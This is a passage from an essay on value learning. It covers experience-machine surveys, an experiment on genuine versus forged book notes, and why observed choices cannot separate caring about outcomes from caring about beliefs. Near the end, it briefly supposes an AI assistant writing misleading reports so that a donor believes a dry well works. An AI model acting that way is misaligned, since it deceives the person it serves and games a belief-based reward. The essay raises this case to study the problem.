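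An earlier run of the experiment, in 2011, isolated the effect of Boris's divided past. When Boris had simply been offered a permanent place in the machine, 48 per cent of students (45 of 93) thought he should take it, compared with 60 per cent (75 of 124) when he had already spent half his life there. The difference of about 12 points falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance and is much smaller than the gap between De Brigard's figures and Nozick's, though here the bias would have to act indirectly, through the reader's sympathy for a stranger's attachment to his life.

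Rowland's main objection is that Weijers not only removed the status quo but also made the machine life much more pleasant than the real one. A reader who thinks that pleasure and reality are both good for Boris, and that this much pleasure outweighs reality, will choose the machine. Rowland calls this view pleasure-weighted non-hedonism and finds signs of it in De Brigard's results. When the alternative was prison, 87 per cent stayed in the machine, but only 50 per cent did when the alternative was wealth in Monaco. People who cared only about keeping the status quo would have answered the same way in both cases.

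Rowland ran the experiment again with the pleasure equalised, using 81 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the new story, half of Boris's most enjoyable experiences have happened in the machine and half in real life. He knows he will be equally happy whichever life he chooses. The machine is extremely safe, and Boris will die unless he actively chooses one of the two lives. Seventy-three of the 81 respondents, or 90 per cent, said that he should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant after all.

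Rowland's form had no box for saying that the two lives are equally good, which is the answer a convinced hedonist should give. Rowland replies that people who saw no difference would have ticked the two boxes about equally often, so a large group of them would have produced many votes for the machine, but there were hardly any such votes. Of the 73 people who chose reality, only one wrote that it made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself.

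That reply deals with respondents who were indifferent and would have chosen at random, but not with the freebie problem that Weijers and Nicholls raised about Crisp's two lives, because Boris doesn't have to give up anything for reality either. Rowland's 90 per cent shows that very few people are indifferent to reality, but it includes both people who would trade reality for a trivial pleasure and people who would give up years of happiness for it.

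Hindriks and Douven offered people an "experience pill" instead of the machine, and 53 per cent accepted it, although only 29 per cent had been willing to use the machine. A preference about reality should not depend on whether the illusion comes from electrodes or a pill. Weijers's account of intuition suggests why the answers differ. He argues that people unconsciously match a strange scenario to the closest things they have experienced, and that the feelings attached to those things influence their judgement. Most people have swallowed a pill and felt better, while a tank and electrodes have few pleasant associations. Guido Löhr tested professional philosophers in 2018 and found them only somewhat more consistent than other people across versions of the thought experiment.

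### Genuine notes and forged ones

All of these respondents were answering hypothetical questions. Economists prefer to study choices with real consequences, but those are hard to arrange here. *Red or Blue Pill?*, Arrieta and Bolte's (2023) preregistered plan for their experiment, illustrates the difficulty with a taxpayer called John. A flood in Arkansas leaves many families homeless, and the government raises taxes to help them, including $100 from John. He never hears about the flood. He dislikes paying taxes, but he would gladly contribute the $100 if he knew about it. Researchers can't find out whether John is better or worse off by giving him a real choice between causes, because he would then know where his money went.

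In Arrieta and Bolte's experiment, participants recruited online make decisions for another participant, whom they know as Alex. Alex will receive two books by economists, *Discovering Prices* by Paul Milgrom and *Who Gets What and Why* by Al Roth. One pair has notes to Alex handwritten by Milgrom and Roth, and the other has forged notes. The participants know that Alex strictly prefers the genuine notes. Neither Alex nor anyone else will be able to tell from the books which pair he has.

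Alex also gets a bonus, which the participants trade off against the notes. *Gonzalo Arrieta defends his dissertation* (2024), a post on Al Roth's blog, quotes the reason for making the bonus a surprise. If Alex knew the possible amounts, he could work out from his payment which books he had probably received, and the experiment depends on his staying unaware.

The measurement uses a price list of twelve questions. The first asks whether Alex should get the genuine notes plus $1 or the forged notes alone. The second offers no money with either, and the rest add money to the forgeries, in amounts that rise from $1 to $50. A participant who chooses the genuine notes when the forgeries come with $5 or less, but switches to the forgeries when they come with $7, thinks that having the genuine notes is worth between $5 and $7 to Alex. Each participant answers the list twice, once assuming that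 Alex learns which notes he got and once assuming that he never does.

Comparing the two amounts separates how much a participant values the fact from how much she values the belief. Let *a* be the value to Alex of having genuine notes, whatever he believes, and *b* the value to him of being certain that they are genuine. If he will learn the truth, sending the genuine pair is worth *a* + *b*. If he won't, his belief stays the same whichever pair arrives, so the genuine pair is worth only *a*. A participant who pays $10 in the first case and $6 in the second is acting as if *a* were $6 and *b* were $4. One who pays the same amount in both cases puts no value on the belief, and one who pays nothing when Alex won't find out puts no value on the fact.

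In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, their paper on the experiment, Arrieta Zefferino and Bolte report that 42 per cent of participants treated Alex's welfare as independent of what he believes, and 22 per cent treated it as wholly a matter of belief. Another 29 per cent cared about both, and paid less for the genuine notes when Alex would never know, but still paid something. So about seven in ten participants (the 42 and 29 per cent combined) were willing to cut Alex's bonus for the sake of a fact he would never discover.

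The researchers also told some participants how likely Alex thought it was that he would get the genuine notes, and they varied this likelihood. The variation can reveal whether people value a third thing, the accuracy of Alex's belief. Let B be the probability that Alex gives to the notes being genuine, and let *c* be the value of his being completely right. Genuine notes make him right to degree B and forged ones to degree 1 − B, so if he never learns the truth, the genuine pair is worth *a* + *c*(2B − 1). If *a* is $6 and *c* is $2, a participant should pay $7.60 when Alex is 90 per cent confident that his notes are genuine, $6 when he thinks either is equally likely, and $4.40 when he is 90 per cent confident that they are fake. The average participant did value accurate beliefs. Hawkins distinguished this preference, for a match between the world and one's picture of it, from the simple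 preference for being loved. Arrieta and Bolte pursued the subject further with the economist B. Douglas Bernheim in *The Welfare Costs of False Beliefs*.

The plan included three hypothetical questions to compare with the choices about Alex. One was about the experience machine and another about John and his $100. In the third, Arrieta and Bolte described an art collective that bought an Andy Warhol drawing worth $20,000, made 999 copies so good that the makers couldn't pick out the original, shuffled all 1,000 together and sold them for $250 each. They asked whether the buyer who unknowingly got the original is better off than the others. The Warhol question is the easiest of the three to interpret, because the lucky buyer loses nothing and no third party benefits. John's case is less clear, because somebody who answers that he is better off may be thinking of the families who have housing.

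### Whether people choose for others as they would for themselves

Arrieta and Bolte acknowledge assuming that participants choose for Alex as they would for themselves. If that assumption is wrong, their figures of 42 per cent and 22 per cent measure how people treat strangers and are weaker evidence of what people want in their own lives.

One worry is that participants may choose carelessly, because their choices reduce Alex's bonus and not their own. *I Choose For You* (2026), a paper on experimental method, calls this standard procedure "no skin in the game", because participants have reason to choose carefully only to the extent that they care about the other person. It proposes an alternative with "skin in the game". But carelessness alone would not produce Arrieta and Bolte's pattern, since participants who ticked at random would have no reason to spend less of Alex's bonus when Alex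 was going to stay ignorant. The researchers also planned to classify participants by whether their written explanations showed that they had understood the task.

Participants may also care too much about how Alex ought to live. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) let people decide which payments, available at different dates, another person could choose from. The deciders frequently removed the impatient options, believing that this was good for the chooser. They acted as if they wanted to bring the other person's choices into line with their own aspirations, rather than to remove temptations they wished they could resist themselves. By analogy, a participant might insist on genuine notes for Alex because she admires people who care about authenticity, even though she would accept a convincing fake herself. Her choice for Alex would still be evidence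 of something she values, but as an ideal she may not live by.

Weijers's surveys suggest that people are more willing to put a stranger in an experience machine than to enter one themselves. Only 16 per cent of his students would enter Nozick's machine, but in 2011, 48 per cent thought that a stranger called Boris should accept a permanent place in one. Some of that gap must come from the wording, since the two scenarios differ in more than who enters the machine. But some of it probably arises because a stranger's life is easier to give up than one's own. A student deciding for Boris doesn't have to picture saying goodbye to anyone. It is hard to say whether this makes her judgement about him less biased or merely less serious, because that depends on whether her attachment to her own life is a mistake or part of what she values.

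A participant may also refuse to send Alex forged notes because she thinks passing off a fake as real is dishonest, whatever its effect on Alex. She would then pay for the genuine notes in both cases, and her choices would look the same as those of someone who thinks reality matters to Alex's welfare. Kagan's deceived businessman raised the same difficulty.

For value learning, the most important feature of the design is that everyone knows Alex wants the genuine notes. The 22 per cent who would not spend a cent of his bonus to satisfy that preference in secret accept that he has it, but treat satisfying it as doing him no good unless he finds out. Their choices reflect the distinction, from the debate about hedonism, between what people want and what is good for them. The 22 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure the share of people who want only appearances, because someone could think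 it pointless to buy Alex the real notes without his knowledge and still want the real ones for herself.

An assistant that chooses on behalf of its user is in the same position as a participant choosing for Alex. If its designers trained it on choices that people make for others, about one in five of the examples would come from people who see no benefit in a real outcome when the appearance is good enough.

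### How strong the preference is

Set side by side, the answers to the machine questions range from 13 per cent for reality to 90 per cent.

| Study | The choice | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Rowland | For Boris, two equally pleasant lives | 90% |
| Weijers | For oneself, whether to enter Nozick's machine | 84% |
| Hindriks and Douven | For oneself, whether to enter the machine | 71% |
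| De Brigard | For oneself, whether to leave, with nothing known about life outside | 54% |
| De Brigard | For oneself, whether to leave for wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven | For oneself, whether to take an experience pill | 47% |
| Weijers | For Boris, with the machine much more pleasant | 45% |
| De Brigard | For oneself, whether to leave for prison | 13% |

Much of this spread is expected if people value reality but also value other things. The two stories about Boris differ mainly in how much pleasure the machine adds. Let *r* be the value that a respondent puts on a real life and *g* the extra pleasure in Weijers's machine. Rowland's machine adds no pleasure, so anyone with *r* above zero chooses reality, and 90 per cent do. In Weijers's version, only those with *r* greater than *g* choose it, and 45 per cent do. About half of the respondents therefore seem to prefer reality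 when the machine adds no pleasure but would give it up for a far more enjoyable life. The comparison is loose, because one sample was New Zealand students and the other was recruited online through an American-run service, and the wording also differed in smaller ways. De Brigard's students show the same trade-off within a single study, where the share choosing reality fell from 50 per cent when their real life was in Monaco to 13 per cent when it was in prison.

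Other differences in people's answers can't be justified this way. Replacing the machine with a pill changed the answers of 24 per cent of Hindriks and Douven's participants, though it makes no difference to whether the resulting life is real. Answers to abstract questions can be inconsistent too. Weijers has asked people without philosophical training whether an event can make their life go better or worse if they never experience its effects, directly or indirectly. They answer confidently, but often contradict themselves when he asks whether an insult behind their back, which they never learn of, would make their life go worse. Predicting a particular person's answer therefore requires knowing how the question will be presented to her, as well as what she values.

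A stable preference for the real thing still appears in all these settings, though its strength differs considerably. Inertia alone would have kept nearly all of De Brigard's students in the machine, and it cannot explain why 90 per cent of Rowland's respondents choose reality for a man who has lived equally in both worlds. Inertia also plays no part when a participant chooses between two pairs of books that Alex has never seen.

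People also differ in how much they care about what is real, which averages hide. Between 16 and 29 per cent would enter Nozick's machine, while at the other extreme three of De Brigard's students chose a real prison over a pleasant illusion. Each person in the machine surveys answers only one question, so the surveys can only sort people into those above and below a single threshold. Arrieta and Bolte's list comes closer to measuring how much each person cares, because participants state the price at which they would give up the real outcome, but so far it has covered only a stranger's books.

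## When choices can show that someone cares about the real outcome

A value-learning system would mostly observe ordinary choices, not answers to questions about hypothetical machines. Everything Ruth did over a year was consistent with both the hypothesis that she wants love and the hypothesis that she wants loving behaviour. With a simpler example than a marriage, we can calculate which choices, if any, could be used to distinguish such hypotheses.

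Ines gives money for a well in a village she will never visit. She picks a contractor, and a few months later she receives a report that the well works or that it failed. Contractor A succeeds with probability 0.9 and contractor B with probability 0.6, and both report honestly. Suppose a working well is worth 1 to her and a failed one 0, and a favourable report is likewise worth 1 and an unfavourable one 0. She gives weight *w* to the well and 1 − *w* to the report, where *w* is now just a number between 0 and 1, not the function *w*(B) from Ruth's marriage. Hiring a contractor is then worth

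*w* × (chance that the well works) + (1 − *w*) × (chance of a favourable report).

For A both chances are 0.9, so the total is 0.9 whatever *w* is. For B the total is 0.6. Ines therefore hires A whether she cares only about the well or only about the report. We would learn nothing about *w* from a thousand more choices between honest contractors.

Contractor C succeeds with probability 0.3 and always reports success, and Ines knows this. Hiring C is worth 0.3*w* + (1 − *w*), or 1 − 0.7*w*. She prefers A when 0.9 > 1 − 0.7*w*, which means *w* > 1/7. If she refuses C, an observer can rule out that she cares almost entirely about reports, but *w* could still be anything from 1/7 to 1. If she accepts C, the observer learns more, because she must be giving at least six sevenths of the weight to the report.

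Ines's refusal of a contractor who always reports success is stronger evidence that she cares about finding water when that contractor digs well. If the contractor actually succeeds with probability *p*, she prefers A only when *w* > 0.1/(1 − *p*), which means *w* must exceed 0.2 when *p* is 0.5, and 0.5 when *p* is 0.8. When the contractor digs nearly as well as A, Ines gives up a guaranteed favourable report for only a small improvement in the chance of water. A series of such offers with different values of *p* would narrow down *w*, as Arrieta and Bolte's price list narrowed down the value of genuine notes.

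### The report and the belief

Few donors want favourable words for their own sake. Ines may instead want to believe that the village has water, which is much harder to distinguish from wanting the village to have it. She knows that C reports success whatever happens, so she learns nothing from C's report and still gives the well a probability of 0.3 after reading it. If she wants to feel confident about the well, she has as much reason to avoid C as someone who wants the well itself.

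The same is true of every contractor, as long as Ines updates her beliefs by the rules of probability (that is, as long as she is a Bayesian) and knows how each contractor reports. Let P(*s*) be her present probability that the well works, and P(*s*|*o*) the probability she will give it after receiving report *o*. Before any report arrives, the average of her possible later beliefs is

E[P(*s*|*o*)] = Σ P(*o*) × P(*s*|*o*) = Σ P(*s* and *o*) = P(*s*).

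The first sum weights each later belief by the chance of the report that would produce it. Each product is the chance that the report arrives and the well works. Adding these products over all possible reports gives the chance that the well works. Ines may end up more or less confident than she is now, but she can't expect to end up more confident on average.

The table adds a contractor D, who succeeds half the time and reports half of the failures as successes.

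| Contractor | Chance the well works | Chance of a favourable report | Belief after a favourable report | Belief after an unfavourable report | Expected later belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | never arises | 0.3 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |

Ines's expected later belief always equals the chance that the well works. If her utility rises linearly with her later belief, she will rank these contractors, and any others, exactly as she would if she cared only about the well. Her refusal of C therefore shows only that she gives some weight to something besides the report, which could be the well or her own confidence that it works.

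### Forgetting, deceiving and choosing for someone else

The result holds only if the person choosing and the person who later forms the belief have the same information about how the report is produced. Suppose Ines can hire C and then take a pill that makes her forget what she knows about C, so that she will trust the report completely. Her later belief that the well works will be 1, although she now puts the chance at 0.3. If she gives weight *w* to the well and 1 − *w* to her belief, hiring C and taking the pill is worth 0.3*w* + (1 − *w*), and she prefers A only if *w* > 1/7. The threshold is the same as before, but here choosing A shows that she gives weight to the well itself and not only to her belief.

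Nozick's experience machine needs memory loss for the same reason. If people remembered entering the tank, even someone who valued only her own beliefs would refuse the machine, because she would get no satisfaction from a novel she knew she hadn't really written. If she would forget the tank, she would accept.

Deception can separate a person's beliefs from the facts only if that person can't anticipate it. If Ines asks a friend to send her good news whatever happens to the well, she will ignore the news when it arrives. The friend could deceive her without being asked, but that would be the friend's choice and no evidence of what Ines wants. The remaining option is for Ines to choose for someone who knows less than she does, such as a brother who trusts C. Arrieta and Bolte's participants did this when they chose books for Alex, and their choices were evidence of what they wanted for someone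 else.

Some people do have to choose for a later self who will have forgotten. A man with early dementia might tell his family what to do if he forgets that his wife has died and asks where she is. If he wants them to tell him the truth, even though it will distress him every time, he seems to value something besides his later peace of mind. He may also dislike the thought of his family lying to him, or expect that he would sense it.

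People are not perfect Bayesians either. Ines might know that a glossy brochure will make her more confident in a project even though it contains no information. She would then expect her confidence to be higher later than it is now, and her choice between a better brochure and a better well would reveal something about whether she cares about the real outcome. But an observer would have to know how easily she expects brochures to sway her.

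### Wanting to know and preferring not to

The argument changes if the value of a belief doesn't rise linearly with confidence. Let *q* be the probability Ines gives to a working well after any report has arrived. Contractor E has the same 0.6 chance of success as B but never reports, so *q* stays at 0.6, whereas with B it goes to 1 or 0. Assume Ines can't act on the news. If she cared only about the well, she would be indifferent between B and E. She would also be indifferent if the value of her belief were linear in *q*.

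If a belief *q* is worth √*q* to her, B gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 and E gives √0.6, or about 0.77, so she prefers not to know. She would even choose a silent contractor with a 0.4 chance of success over B, because √0.4 is about 0.63. If a belief is worth *q*², B still gives 0.6 but E gives only 0.36, so she wants the report. She would then choose an honest contractor with a 0.4 chance of success over a silent one with a 0.6 chance. Someone who cared only about the well would never accept a lower chance of water in exchange for silence or for news she can't use, so choices like these can show that Ines cares about her belief.

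No such choice can show that she also cares about the well. Suppose her utility depends in any way on both whether the well works and what she believes about it. After the report, *q* is her probability that the well works, so her expected utility is *q* times the utility of a working well plus 1 − *q* times the utility of a failed one, with her belief at *q* in both cases. That depends only on *q*. So even if Ines cares about the well, someone who cares only about her own beliefs could make all the same choices. For example, a value of *q*² could come entirely from her belief, or it could be the average of *q*, the expected value she gets from the well, and 2*q*² − *q*, the value she gets from her belief.

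Similarly, choices don't show whether someone cares about the truth of their beliefs. Hawkins described a version of Ruth who wants to know whether Martin loves her, whatever the answer is. If her utility is 1 minus the squared gap between her belief *q* and the fact, its expected value is 1 − *q*(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is 0 or 1. She makes the same choices as someone who just finds uncertainty unpleasant.

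Economists have tried to explain real attitudes to information with utility of this kind. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, model a person who picks the source of information that maximises the expected utility of her later beliefs, which she updates by Bayes' rule. They find that the model has several shortcomings as long as the updating stays Bayesian, though it might seem well suited to people who avoid bad news. So when a real donor refuses to hear about a well, an observer shouldn't assume that she is a Bayesian with a curved utility function. She may be handling evidence in some other way, and then the expected-belief result would not apply to her.

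### When the donor is wrong about the contractor

So far Ines has known the truth about C. Suppose instead that she thinks C is honest and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. She hires C over A, because 0.95 is more than 0.9. She would do this at any value of *w*, so we can't learn from her choice how much she cares about reports.

A learner that knows C's true record, and assumes that Ines knows it too, will conclude that *w* is at most 1/7. Under the exp(β × expected utility) formula with β = 10, the learner expects a donor who cares only about the well to hire C with probability 0.0025, and a donor who cares only about reports to do so with probability 0.73. Ines's first choice of C therefore favours the second hypothesis by about 300 to 1. C reports success, so Ines is pleased and hires C again, and the odds rise to nearly 90,000 to 1. If the learner's estimate of *w* falls below 0.1, it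 will rank a contractor who digs nothing and always reports success above A.

This mistake comes from assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, a standard assumption in economics called rational expectations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences from a series of choices. In both fields, the unknowns are the person's rewards, her beliefs about what her actions lead to, and how much she discounts the future. By Rawat and Rust's count, a problem with two situations and two actions has eleven unknowns, while the choices supply two numbers. Researchers can remove most of the unknowns by assuming rational expectations. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and it is false for Ines.

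When the reward is known, choices can sometimes be used to infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players that took the reward as known, since a server wants to win the game. With some further assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could use the direction of serves to infer how the players thought each serve would affect their chances of winning. The same method can't be used for Ines, because her reward is in dispute.

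Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result about this kind of mistake, where the learner assumes one rule for what each action leads to and the person acts on another. Under all the standard models of behaviour, the learner then has no guarantee of finding a reward function that recommends the right actions, however slightly the two rules differ. This is a worst-case result, so it shows only that some people's rewards would mislead the learner. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward but a more accurate model reduced them. For Ines, a more accurate model would have to estimate what she believes about C.

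### Wills, anonymous gifts, originals and inspections

People make real choices that seem to show concern for things they will never experience. The best examples rule out simple forms of self-interest, but they leave open whether the person cares about the outcome itself or about believing that it happens.

A will takes effect after its author can no longer receive reports, so she can't be writing it for their sake. But she may still be writing it for the confidence it gives her while she is alive. A woman who signs her will at fifty may have thirty years of confidence that her children will be provided for, and by the expected-belief result, her best way to get that confidence is to write a will that really provides for them. A will signed on the last day of her life would bring only hours of it. If people took as much trouble over late wills as over early ones, that would suggest they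 weren't doing it for peace of mind. However, a dying person gives up very little by leaving money to others, since she has almost no other use for it.

The size of an estate is weaker evidence still. Some people die with savings because they didn't know how long they would live or how much care they would need. Others tell their children about the inheritance so that the children will visit. An annuity pays an income for life and nothing afterwards. Buying one would let a person spend more on herself, so she makes a real sacrifice if she refuses it to leave money to her children. But people also refuse annuities because they distrust insurers or want cash for emergencies.

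An anonymous donor has no audience to impress, but she may still take pleasure in the act of giving, which economists call warm glow, and she may stay anonymous so that other charities don't ask her for money. Her choice between charities can partly test for warm glow. If she simply enjoys giving, she has no reason to prefer one well-building charity to another at the same price. If she looks up their records and picks the one with more success, she must care about something that depends on success. Her choice doesn't show whether she cares about the well itself or about her confidence in it.

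Choices among several recipients can help show whether someone cares about other people or has private reasons for helping them. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) divides each person's reward into her own separate reward and a level of altruism, which determines how much other people's rewards count for her. Even if an observer knows how altruistic everyone is, their separate rewards stay ambiguous unless the observer sees them interact in more than one group. The same condition applies to gifts, since a single gift to one village could come from concern for its residents or from a private attachment to the project. A donor who gives to many different villages is more likely to care about people in general. But this method assumes that caring about others means caring how they really fare, so it can't test whether the donor would be satisfied with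 believing that they fare well.

Collectors pay far more for an original painting than for a copy that looks identical. Often they are paying for resale value or status, or to avoid embarrassment if an expert later exposed a copy. Even a buyer with none of these motives would know which painting she had bought and could enjoy knowing it was the original. For her choice to show whether she wants the original itself or just the belief that she owns it, she would have to choose between the paintings and then forget which one she chose.

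Paying for an inspection is evidence that someone cares about more than favourable reports, but it doesn't by itself show that she cares about the real outcome. If Ines cared only about favourable reports and already had one from C, she would never pay for a check that could only spoil it. Now suppose she has hired the silent contractor E and can send an engineer to check the well. If nobody can repair a failed well, knowing its condition does the village no good, and an Ines who cared only about the well would pay nothing to find out. Paying anyway would show that she values knowing. If a repair is possible, the inspection raises the chance of water and her expected later belief that there is water by the same amount, so paying for it doesn't show which of the two she cares about. An announced inspection may also make the contractor dig more carefully.

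Refusing an inspection is just as ambiguous. *Emotional Decision-Makers and Anomalous Attitudes towards Information* (Barigozzi and Levaggi, 2008) analyses a person for whom accurate information leads to better decisions but can be painful. Suppose that believing the well works with probability *q* is worth √*q* to Ines, and that a failed well can be repaired with probability *r*. Without an inspection, her belief of 0.6 is worth √0.6, or about 0.77. With a free inspection and an attempted repair if the well has failed, she has a 0.6 chance of being certain that it works and a 0.4 chance of a belief of *r*, for an expected value of 0.6 + 0.4√*r*. She accepts only if *r* is above about 0.19. Below that, she refuses a free chance to help the village, and an observer might conclude that she doesn't care about it. But she could value her beliefs at √*q* partly because she cares about the well,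 and still refuse because her dread of bad news is stronger.

### Would a perfectly rational donor be easier to read?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann study how much an observer can infer about a person's preferences without assuming anything about how rational she is. They describe the person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all of her biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, and they show that any reward function can produce it, given a suitable planner.

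If Ines always hires A, for example, she may want working wells and choose sensibly, or she may want failed wells and always do the opposite of what would get her one. She may also want nothing and hire A out of habit, or she may like hiring A. Watching her in new situations won't show which explanation is right, because the observer can adjust the planner to fit whatever she does next. A system that had to act on her behalf without knowing her planner couldn't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible system.

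Scientists usually handle such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given planner and reward, and they find that this preference doesn't help here. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the Ines who wants failed wells is about as simple as the one who wants working wells. Empty explanations, such as pure habit, are among the simplest because they only restate the behaviour. A sensible account of a real person has to specify all her biases and their strengths, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with supporting examples from psychology, that such an account must be long. Their results also assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

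Even so, people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that humans share assumptions about preferences and rationality that they didn't learn from observation alone.

If the observer knows that Ines is perfectly rational, they can rule out the explanation that she wants failed wells and always blunders. They can't rule out that she just likes hiring A, since a rational person can like anything. Rawat and Rust give a general way to construct such explanations. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it, the reward fits her behaviour perfectly. Changing the contractors' records would help in this case. If A's success rate fell to 0.2 and Ines switched to B, the observer could conclude that she hadn't been hiring A for its own sake.

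Changing the records doesn't help to show whether Ines cares about the well or her belief in it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, explain why this kind of ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. They show that when reward depends on what an action leads to, behaviour can't distinguish between reward functions that give every action the same expected reward. If Ines hires C, she gets 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0 if she cares about the well, and 0.3 for certain if she cares about her belief. The expected reward is the same in both cases, as it is for every other contractor she could hire, so the expected-belief result is an instance of this more general ambiguity.

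Skalse and colleagues also show when the ambiguity is harmless. A system that only has to choose among the same contractors as Ines can use either reward function, since A is the best choice under both. But if actions start to have different results, the learned reward function may be badly wrong wherever the results have changed. An AI assistant could cause such a change itself. If it can write reports that Ines has no reason to distrust, it can raise her belief to 1 while the well stays dry. The best action then differs between the two reward functions, and her past choices give no evidence for one over the other.

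Economists know of another ambiguity that remains even when people choose rationally. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. An observer wants to learn from her bets how likely she thinks his recovery is. But she loves him, so money would mean more to her if he were well enough to enjoy it with her, and her bets depend on this as well as on her beliefs. Suppose she is just willing to pay $10,000 for a policy that pays out $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must put his chance of recovery at 90 per cent. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her when he recovers, the same decision implies 75 per cent. The observer can't tell which is right from any set of ordinary bets. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, admitted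 to the economist Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

Tsakas avoids the problem by adding something the wife has no stake in. Suppose the husband has an even chance of receiving an experimental drug or a placebo, and nobody tells her which. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he received, so bets about the drug can reveal her beliefs about it. She might put the chance that he received the drug at 80 per cent if he recovers and 40 per cent if he doesn't. Since the overall chance that he received it is 50 per cent, she must give his recovery a probability of 25 per cent. She must also give him a 10 per cent chance of recovery on the placebo, which is the chance of recovery she gave him before anyone mentioned the drug.

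An observer trying to learn what Ines believes about C would have the same problem, because Ines might value money more if the well failed and she had to pay for another. Tsakas's method could help if somebody eventually inspects the well. But Ines would learn something about the well from whether she was paid, and the method can't be used for facts that nobody ever establishes, such as whether Martin loves Ruth.

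Perfect rationality wouldn't prevent Ines from having false beliefs either. If C has forged references and she has no reason to doubt them, it is rational for her to think C is honest, and the learner will misjudge her just as badly. Rationality even makes it harder to tell whether she cares about the well or about her belief in it, because a perfect Bayesian never expects to fool herself.

### People whom no choice affects

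Ines may also care about things she cannot affect. Suppose she hopes that wells are working in a distant region that no charity can reach. Let *k* be the weight she gives to those wells and *m* the chance that they work. Hiring A is now worth 0.9 + *km* and hiring B is worth 0.6 + *km*. Because *km* is the same for both, it cancels out of every comparison. She would make the same choices if *k* were very large, zero, or even negative, meaning that she wanted those wells to fail.

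*The Pointers Problem*, an essay by John Wentworth, gives the happiness of people one will never meet as an example, and stresses that the difficulty would remain for a perfect Bayesian. Skalse and colleagues have a formal counterpart, in which a person's behaviour doesn't constrain the reward for events that can't happen where she was observed. This does no harm as long as the learner can't bring about those events either. But an AI system might be able to reach the distant region when Ines can't, and it would then need to know the value of *k*.

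We can estimate *k* from Ines's behaviour only by extrapolating from what she has shown elsewhere. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* argues that people care about much more than they can demonstrate through their actions, and proposes inferring some values from others, on the grounds that human values have a rational structure. If Ines has paid for wells in six countries where she knows nobody, we can reasonably suppose that she cares about strangers in a seventh. But someone who gives only where she can make a difference would give the same gifts whether she cared about everyone or only about the people she felt responsible for.

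## Learning from people whose beliefs are false or whose view is partial

When Ines hires contractor C because she wrongly thinks C digs good wells, a learner that assumes she knows C's record will infer that she cares about reports rather than water. One remedy is to estimate her beliefs together with what she wants.

### Inferring beliefs along with preferences

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built on earlier models of people with false beliefs and added a systematic bias. They describe a person by her utilities, her beliefs about the world, how steeply she discounts the future, whether she foresees her own lapses, and how randomly she chooses. Call one complete setting of all these θ. For any θ, the model gives a probability to each sequence of actions, and Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards:

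P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

The bias is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*. With *k* = 1 and steps of a day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110. When day 30 arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100. A naive person doesn't foresee this change, while a sophisticated one does and plans around it.

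The model's test cases use a small grid map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice sets out on the shortest path to the café but goes into a donut shop she passes on the way. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she would have gone to the other branch, which was nearer. So a learner that assumes she knows the map infers either that she is naive and likes the café somewhat more than donuts, or that she chooses very randomly. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donuts, which suggests that she is sophisticated.

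The inference changes if Beth may be misinformed. Suppose the noodle shop on her route is closed. She may have wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the café. Her route is evidence that she likes noodles if she probably thought the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed. The learner therefore has to estimate her taste and belief together, keeping track of which combinations fit her route.

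Nobody can check what an imaginary walker wants, so Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges. They told 120 people that the walker knew the map, and these people rated temptation as the best explanation for both routes. Another 71 people, who weren't told this, explained one of the routes in their own words. They could suppose that the walker didn't know the nearer donut shop was open, that she preferred the farther one, or that she gave in to temptation. Their three most likely kinds of explanation for each route matched the model's, and both rankings put false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation.

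In a last test, a walker ate donuts twice and went to the café once. The model put the probability that she preferred the café at 59 per cent, because temptation could explain the donuts, whereas counting meals would suggest that she preferred donuts. Of 50 human judges, 27 also chose the café. That split is too even to show what most people would answer, though almost nobody would have chosen the café by counting meals.

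These comparisons show that the model reproduces ordinary human guesses, which could be wrong. Evans and colleagues list a better standard as a priority for later work.

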